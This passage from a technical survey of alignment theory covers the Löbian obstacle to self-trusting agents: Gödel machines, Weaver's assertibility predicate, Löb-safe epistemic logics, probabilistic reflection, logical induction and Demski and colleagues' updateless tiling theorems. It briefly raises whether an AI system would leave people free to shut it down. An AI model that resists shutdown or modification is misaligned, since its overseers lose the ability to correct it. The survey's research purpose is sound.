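Fallenstein and Soares applied the same analysis to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. A Gödel machine can't approve a rewrite into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory, because it can't prove the theory consistent. It also can't prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is, which it must do before approving one. This is because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, and a machine with an inconsistent theory can prove that any policy is an improvement, including the best one, so it might adopt the best policy if it carries on.

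More recent work on tiling has moved from proofs to agents that maximise expected utility. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify it, even if it could. They study updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, because for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it. But this version gives up the Vingean principle, since the agent has worked out in advance everything it will do.

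In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time and can be uncertain about the rest. The theorem needs a further assumption here, because such an agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to choose twice between a green and a red button, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red too. The further assumption is that whenever one plan is at least as good as another overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The proof-based agent couldn't prove that its successor's reasoning was sound, and this theorem holds because something similar is assumed.

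*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on programs that repeatedly improve themselves, gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a bounded number of steps. The bound alone would not help a proof-based agent. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that the successor is safe for ten steps, then it is" only when T already proves that the successor is safe for ten steps, and the same is true of permanent safety. Parametric polymorphism needed a special axiom as well as a limited number of steps. If approximate trust avoids the obstacle, it must accept something weaker than proof.

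## Replacing proof with assertibility, weaker belief or probability

The parent knows that its successor has proved b→G, but it needs to conclude b→G itself. The approaches that use infinite sequences of theories or the constant κ keep this requirement and change the theory. We could instead change the requirement. The parent could accept a conclusion weaker than b→G, use a notion of belief with weaker laws than provability, or require only a high probability.

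The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2, D3 and the diagonal lemma, so if the theorem fails for a predicate P, at least one of them must fail too. That does not guarantee full trust, because D1 and the diagonal lemma alone prevent a consistent theory from proving P(A)→A for every A.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

An agent that acts on □A, □□A and so on, as well as on A, can still get stuck. If it proves "A or □A", then A is true in either case, provided its theory is sound, but the agent has proved neither half and can't act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives this example and proposes a new predicate, "is assertible". A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which need not be a formal proof in any particular theory. We write W(A) for "A is assertible". The axioms are:

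- W(A and B) holds exactly when W(A) and W(B) both hold, and W(A or B) exactly when at least one of them does.
- W(for every n, F(n)) holds exactly when W(F(n)) holds for every n.
- If W(F(n)) holds for some n, then so does W(there is an n such that F(n)).
- W(A→B)→(W(A)→W(B)).
- A→W(A). Weaver calls this "capture".

Weaver accepts Capture, A→W(A), even though A→□A is false whenever A is true but unprovable, because he reads the implication constructively. To establish A→W(A), we only have to turn any justification of A into a justification of W(A), which is easy if we can always recognise a justification when we have one. The logic is therefore intuitionistic for sentences that contain W, though arithmetic keeps the law of excluded middle.

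The converse, W(A)→A, is not an axiom. Weaver calls it "release" and considers it circular, because it would affirm every justification at once, including those that use release.

Without release, let L be a sentence equivalent to ¬W(L). If we assume L, we get ¬W(L) from the equivalence and W(L) from capture, which is a contradiction. So we have ¬L, and by capture W(¬L). But we can't refute W(L). We can only show that it would make ⊥ assertible. With release, W(L) would imply L, which we have refuted, so we would have ¬W(L). But ¬W(L) is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent. Excluded middle would be nearly as bad, since it would let us prove W(⊥), which follows from both W(L) and ¬W(L).

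Let T* be T with these axioms for W, induction for formulas that contain W, and one more axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. From now on □ expresses provability in T*. Weaver's main theorem is that T* proves □A→W(A), and proves it for all sentences in a single general statement:

1. All the axioms of T* except the last are assertible, because the last axiom states this.
2. The last axiom is assertible by capture.
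3. If A and A→B are assertible, so is B.
4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of a proof in T* is assertible.

This is the sense in which the system "effectively verifies its own soundness". T* also proves that its consistency is assertible. It proves that, for each number n, it has a proof of the statement "n does not code a proof of ⊥". Each such statement is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "for every n", so is Con(T*).

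T* still does not prove Con(T*), by G2. Löb's theorem also applies to W. Capture gives D1, and it gives D3 when applied to the sentence W(A). The axiom for implication is D2. The diagonal lemma holds in T*, and the direct proof of Löb's theorem does not need excluded middle. So T* proves W(A)→A only when it already proves A. Weaver's proposal therefore keeps all the premises of Löb's theorem and changes what the agent asks for from □A→A to □A→W(A).

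This is a big concession, because all the axioms remain true if W holds of every sentence, including ⊥. Weaver uses this interpretation to show that T* is consistent if T is. The same interpretation shows that T* proves no arithmetical sentence that T does not, and that T* can't prove that any sentence is not assertible. So T* can't rule out that "every theorem is assertible" is trivially true.

### Acting on assertible statements

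W affects the agent only through a new rule, which Weaver calls the box rule. Under this rule, if A permits an action, so does W(A). To show that the rule is safe, Weaver proves from outside the system that if T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T* proves none of A, W(A), W(W(A)) and so on.

Consistency of T would not be enough. Let T be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. T* then proves □⊥, and hence W(⊥). Since ⊥ implies everything, T* proves that every sentence is assertible, so the box rule permits every action.

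If T is sound, the rule handles several cases that the original agent could not. Suppose the agent builds an assistant that only looks for proofs and reports that it has proved A. The agent concludes □A, then W(A), and may act without checking the proof. If the agent has proved "A or □A", W(A) follows from either half. The rule also covers the case of the valve that opens when a Goodstein sequence reaches 0. PA proves that each of these sequences provably reaches 0, so it is assertible that they all do, and an agent based on PA can start the machine although it can't prove Goodstein's theorem.

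But the box rule is not enough for the original problem, in which the successor acts for itself. Suppose the successor performs b only after proving b→G.

1. T* proves b→□(b→G), from the successor's design.
2. By Weaver's theorem, T* proves b→W(b→G).
3. By capture, T* proves b→W(b).
4. Together these give b→W(G).

The box rule would let the parent act on W(b→G), but the parent has only b→W(G), and the axioms do not let us derive the first from the second. If we changed the rule so that agents act on b→W(G), the successor would use the changed rule too. The parent would then get only b→W(W(G)), and each further handover would add another W.

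Weaver solves this by letting the number of W's decrease along the chain. Agent number i must prove that its action makes G assertible κᵢ times over, where the axioms for the new constants state that κ₁ = κ₂+1, κ₂ = κ₃+1 and so on. The extra W from each handover makes up the difference between the successor's requirement and its parent's, so all the agents can use the same theory. Parametric polymorphism also lowers a number at each handover, but its κ can be any ordinary natural number, whereas Weaver's constants can't all be ordinary, because no sequence of natural numbers decreases forever. The axioms are consistent, since any finite selection of them can be true together, but the whole set holds only in nonstandard structures. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard and suspects that this is unavoidable.

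This matters because the guarantee from outside covers only an ordinary number of W's. The parent's argument also requires only that the successor act on the basis of a proof. It therefore seems to allow a chain in which each agent merely activates the next and none achieves G, as in the procrastination paradox. Weaver more cautiously suggests letting the second machine prove theorems but not act, which solves the problem of the assistant without addressing that of the successor.

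### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and computer scientists have long described ideal reasoners with modal logics in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", written here as Know(A) and Bel(A). The usual axioms for knowledge include Know(A)→A for every A, because one can't know anything false. This has the same form as the soundness schema, so Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks what happens if such an agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, such as "I do not know this sentence".

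The standard logic of knowledge, S5, becomes inconsistent when self-referential sentences are available. It has counterparts of D1 and D2, and from its axiom that an agent knows when it does not know something, one can derive that the agent also knows when it does, Know(A)→Know(Know(A)), which is the counterpart of D3. Löb's theorem follows, and since Know(A)→A is an axiom for every A, every sentence is known and therefore true. The same happens in S4, the logic Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge in the 1960s, which takes the counterpart of D3 as an axiom.

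The standard logic of belief, KD45, lacks the truth axiom because beliefs can be false. It instead requires beliefs to be consistent (¬Bel(⊥)). But KD45 also has counterparts of D1 to D3, so by G2 it can't consistently prove ¬Bel(⊥). Ahrenbach finds the same problem in Kraus and Lehmann's system, which combines knowledge and belief.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that keep the truth axiom for knowledge and the consistency of belief but drop D3 for both. Their agents do not always know what they know or believe that they believe what they believe. Both logics also drop the axioms about knowing what one does not know and believing that one does not believe something, because these would bring D3 back. They differ in one axiom that connects belief to knowledge:

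- In the logic of reasonable belief, an agent that believes A does not believe that it doesn't know A.
- In the logic of supported belief, an agent that believes A does not know that it doesn't know A. This is a weaker requirement, because knowledge entails belief.

Dropping D3 blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but the inconsistency for knowledge remains because both logics keep the truth axiom and D1, the rule that the agent knows every theorem. These two and the diagonal lemma are enough to derive a contradiction. The lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to ¬Know(D). The truth axiom then refutes Know(D), so D is a theorem, and by D1 the agent knows D.

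Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb safe" if every operator whose laws rule out knowing or believing a contradiction fails to satisfy at least one premise of Löb's theorem. This does not guarantee that the logic stays consistent when we add sentences like D. Both logics are consistent without such sentences, but S5 is too, so this does not show that they stay consistent with them.

One might object that a logic of knowledge doesn't need these sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand them, and that game theorists already use a self-referential notion, common knowledge: A is common knowledge if A is true and everyone knows that A is common knowledge. But this example doesn't settle the matter, because S5 with common knowledge is consistent. The trouble comes from sentences which state that they are not known, or that some arbitrary conclusion follows if they are known.

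Replacing proof with a weaker notion of belief works better. The first of Kurahashi's three Rosser predicates satisfies D1 and D2, and T proves that it does not hold of ⊥, so a notion of belief can satisfy these laws even when the diagonal lemma holds. An agent with such beliefs can prove that it never believes a contradiction, but not that its beliefs are true in general, which is what the parent needs to show about its successor.

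Dropping the truth axiom and keeping Löb's theorem would also restore consistency. Ahrenbach rejects this because it "goes against the entire history of Western philosophical thought", but describes programs that do well with Löb's theorem and without the truth axiom. Andrew Critch designed programs that can read one another's code and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by using a version of Löb's theorem with a limit on the length of proofs.

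### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues start from this observation. Suppose a system's language has a symbol P(A) for the probability that the system itself assigns to A, and replace □A with "P(A) is at least 90%". Let A be 0 = 1. The system proves ¬A, so it also proves that P(¬A) is above 99%. If it can prove that P(A) and P(¬A) add up to 1, it proves that P(A) is below 90%. It therefore proves "if P(A) is at least 90%, then A", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. But it does not prove A, so Löb's theorem fails.

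We have to give up the exact form of D3. For probabilities, it would require that whenever P(A) is at least 90%, the system is practically certain that P(A) is at least 90%. Armstrong allows a margin, which can be as small as we like but not zero, so that the system is certain only that P(A) is at least, say, 89.9%.

This blocks the direct proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose the system proves "if P(B) is at least 80%, then B", and let G be equivalent to "if P(G) is at least 90%, then B". If P(G) is at least 90.1%, the system assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is at least 90%". Together with G, this gives B a probability above 80%, so B follows. The system therefore proves "if P(G) is at least 90.1%, then B". To prove G, it would need the same result for 90%, and a smaller margin would narrow this gap without closing it.

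Armstrong's example removes an obstacle but does not yet supply any trust. It concerns a sentence that the system refutes, and the Rosser predicate gives the same result. But the parent needs to trust its successor about actions that the parent has not assessed.

Also in 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues proposed a theory in which a system knows its own probabilities to within any margin above zero. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the result, warned that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would also require a version a computer could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using that version.

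### What a logical inductor believes about its later beliefs

Three years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) described a computable system, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day while a separate process slowly lists the theorems of T. We can think of the probability of a sentence A as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

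A logical inductor learns to trust T in a limited way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to T having no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n increases. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do this too, but the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before it could find their contradictions.

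The inductor never becomes certain of Con(T), however. Its probability for any sentence that T neither proves nor refutes approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and the limit for Con(T) need not be high. By Löb's theorem, if T does not prove A, it does not prove the corresponding instance of the soundness schema, □A→A, so the inductor's probability for that instance also stays below 1 in the limit.

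The inductor's self-trust concerns its later probabilities, which may rest on patterns as well as proofs. Its probability for a sentence today is approximately the probability it expects to assign later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) shows that this property alone is compatible with complete distrust. Suppose a reasoner gives A a probability of 50%, and is sure that it will later assign 0% if A is true and 100% if A is false. Its expected later probability is 50%, which matches its present one, but it is sure that the probability it later assigns will be wrong.

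The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let A₁, A₂, … be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let day m be a later day that depends on n. For a given probability p and a small margin δ, define two quantities:

- V is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- X is 0 if the inductor's probability for Aₙ on day m is p or less, and 1 if it is p+δ or more. In between, X rises in a straight line.

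Let Eₙ be the inductor's expectation on day n. The theorem states that

Eₙ(V·X) ≥ p·Eₙ(X), up to an error that approaches 0 as n grows.

Dividing by Eₙ(X) gives an approximate reading: if the inductor learned today that it will later give Aₙ a probability above p, it would immediately give Aₙ a probability of at least p. For example, learning that it will later give Aₙ a probability above 95% would raise its probability to at least 95% today, even from a low starting value.

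*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* presents this as a replacement for □A→A. "T proves A" becomes "I will later be confident of A", and the inductor concludes that A has probability at least p, not that A is true.

X has to rise gradually because the theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on day m, the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the inductor learned that the later probability will be 50% or more, it could conclude that Aₙ is false, so it should not defer to its later self. If it learned only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it couldn't tell whether that probability will be below 50%, and would give Aₙ about 50%. Similarly, the inductor's knowledge of its own current probabilities is reliable only up to a margin that shrinks over time. As in Armstrong's argument, exact D3 is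 the premise that fails.

An agent that acts on high probabilities would therefore have good reason to leave a decision to its later self, without first finding the proof or repeating the calculation. This answers much of the original difficulty, but only for a weaker kind of trust and with no guarantee for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would still be one if all its beliefs on day 23 were ruined. Dividing by Eₙ(X) also magnifies the error when the later belief is unlikely, so the theorem guarantees little about rare cases. The theorem is also about one program at two different times, so it does not cover a successor that forms its beliefs in some other way. Nor does a logical inductor have a procedure for choosing actions, such as whether to build such a successor.

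### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues write about choosing actions. They define trust as not wanting to modify the other agent. This definition covers cases that don't involve proofs, such as whether an AI system would leave people free to shut it down.

An agent can also fail to trust itself for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent refuses, because paying would now only lose it $10. So before the toss, it would like to modify its later self to pay. An updateless agent avoids this conflict by paying.

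For the updateless agent that chooses one response at a time, the argument for self-trust is by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly preferred to modify itself. Some plan without self-modification produces the same outward behaviour, so it is just as good overall. Demski and colleagues assume that each action in that plan also looks at least as good on its own, which contradicts the strict preference. They admit they can't justify this assumption, and it contains most of what they wanted to explain.

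They therefore prove another theorem, in which the agent reasons about how it will decide. It considers an action now that would force a particular choice later.

1. Forcing the choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it, if the agent would have made that choice anyway. This is a more detailed version of the assumption about outward behaviour.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a present action and a later choice.
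3. The agent expects to do at least as well if its later choice is whichever one belongs to the best combination, even though it doesn't yet know which choice that is.
4. The agent is certain that this is also the choice its later self will consider best.
5. It knows that its later self takes whatever action it considers best. So leaving the later choice open is at least as good as forcing it.

The theorem also assumes that a self-modification changes only one later choice and does not force further self-modifications. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, which is an improvement, but line 3 requires it to know, or overestimate, the value of a choice it can't yet identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent must also form expectations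 about its own expectations, which brings back the problems of self-reference that logical inductors handle only approximately. Demski and colleagues call their results "mathematical sketches".

The parent originally wanted to know that its successor's conclusions are true. Even a complete theorem of this kind would instead be about the agent's own expectations, which may be badly mistaken. An agent that wrongly expects its successor to do well does not want to modify it, and so trusts it by this definition. The theorems also show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so if indifferent.

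Demski and colleagues suggest basing the agent's expectations on logical induction, but this causes new problems. An updateless agent relies on the beliefs it started with, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor has also assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences on any given day, and a sentence that lists all of those probabilities is too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor to deal with such long sentences, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that some version of this approach will give a more realistic theorem.

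A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken line 3. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, self-modification looks better than the alternatives by at most ε. The follow-up then describes an agent that learns from repeated decisions and argues that the average error approaches zero over time. The argument needs further assumptions. One is that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another, though the follow-up also looks for ways to avoid assuming this.

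An average error of zero still allows rare large errors, and one permanent self-modification made when such an error occurs could end the agent's trustworthy behaviour. Learning may not help because, as Demski and colleagues note, an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in any finite time.
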